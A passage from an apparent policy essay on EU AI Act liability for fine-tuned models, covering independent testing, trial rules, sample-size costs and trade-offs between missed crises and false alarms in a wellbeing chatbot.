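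Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models. If a developer did not take part, a new law could presume that its base model was at fault until the developer showed otherwise. The developer could do this by showing evidence to a neutral third party, without publishing the model.

The choice of tests matters as much as who runs them. A firm that writes its own test can, even unintentionally, train its model to pass that test and little else. It would be better for outside clinicians to write the conversations, keep them secret and set the passing marks before training starts. The test should include crises as well as harmless conversations that sound alarming, such as the nursing student's. It should also cover unrelated subjects and the dangerous requests that the base model refused.

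Testing a new version on real users would provide better evidence, but it can create a legal problem. Schnurr explains that sending some users to an updated version of a high-risk system might count as research or as releasing a modified system. If the authority takes the second view, the test itself could trigger a new conformity assessment, even if the firm ran it to show that none was needed. Article 60 of the AI Act offers a regulated route for such trials, which requires a testing plan, registration, official oversight and the participants' informed consent. But a firm would probably struggle to get meaningful consent from someone who has just started talking about suicide.

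The cost depends mostly on what the firm has to prove. Suppose a clinician costs €60 an hour and takes five minutes to judge each conversation, so each judgement costs €5. The table uses standard sample-size formulas, with a 5% error rate and an 80% chance that the test succeeds if the firm is right. The second and third rows assume that training has not changed the true rate of false alarms.

| What the test should detect or establish | Conversations for each version | Cost of judging both versions |
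|---|---|---|
| Missed crises have fallen from 10% to 4% | 280 | €2,800 |
| False alarms, at 2% before training, have risen by no more than one percentage point | 2,400 | €24,000 |
| False alarms have risen by no more than half a point | 9,700 | €97,000 |
| A rare harmful reply has doubled from one in 1,000 conversations to two | 23,500 | €235,000 |

Proving a large improvement costs little, but ruling out side effects can cost more than the training. The third test alone would use almost all of the €100,000 the firm could spend on duties in the original example. An AI judge could make the last test cheaper by reading every conversation and passing one in twenty to a clinician, which would cut the clinicians' bill to about €12,000. But the firm would find only the failures the AI judge detected.

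Testing for many risks at once also makes false alarms likely. Suppose the firm tests for 20 separate risks, none of which has changed, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an increase. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A rule that counted any measured increase in any risk would therefore apply to most harmless training by accident. The law would need to state in advance which risks matter and how large an increase counts.

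### When one risk falls and another rises

Even a perfect test would not settle every case, because crisis training often reduces one risk and raises another. Suppose the wellbeing chatbot has 100,000 conversations, 100 of them with people in crisis. Training cuts the share of missed crises from 10% to 4%, so the chatbot recognises six more people in crisis. It also raises the false alarm rate from 2% to 3%, so about 1,000 more people get a crisis message they did not need. The training is worthwhile if missing one person in crisis is worse than about 167 false alarms, and most people would probably think it is.

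Suppose a company gives the same model to schoolchildren as a homework chatbot, and only 10 of its 100,000 conversations involve a crisis. The training still causes about 1,000 more false alarms, but it catches fewer than one extra crisis on average, or about 1,670 false alarms for each additional crisis recognised. That might still be worth it, but the decision is harder, especially if pupils who get irrelevant warnings stop confiding in the chatbot. The two products could have identical test scores, so a base-model developer could not tell from a general benchmark whether the training had made both safer.

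Under a strict risk-increase test, the extra false alarms would count as a new or greater hazard, however many crises the chatbot caught. The American court that struck down the exemption for pollution controls took a similar view of trade-offs between pollutants. Hacker and Holweg would instead accept one higher risk if the training reduced the risks that matter most. However, they also call a change substantial if it substantially increases even one relevant risk, and they give no figure for what counts as a substantial increase.

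An authority could instead set a separate limit for each main risk, as American regulators can do when they approve a plan for a medical device. It might allow a wellbeing chatbot to miss at most 5% of crises and raise false alarms in at most 3% of ordinary conversations. The firm could then retrain the chatbot as often as it liked within those limits. The authority could also forbid any significant rise in the share of missed crises, to stop a good chatbot from getting worse until it only just passed.

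Clinicians, users and companies may disagree about where to set the limits. But the authority could set them openly, once for each kind of product, so that every small firm wouldn't have to guess how a court would weigh a missed crisis against a false alarm.

Approval from the authority would not settle claims by people the trade-off harmed. Suppose the unmodified model would have recognised a user's distress but the modified model missed it. Under Hacker and Holweg's proposed comparison, the firm would be liable to that user's family because only the modified model failed, even if the training had helped many more people than it harmed.
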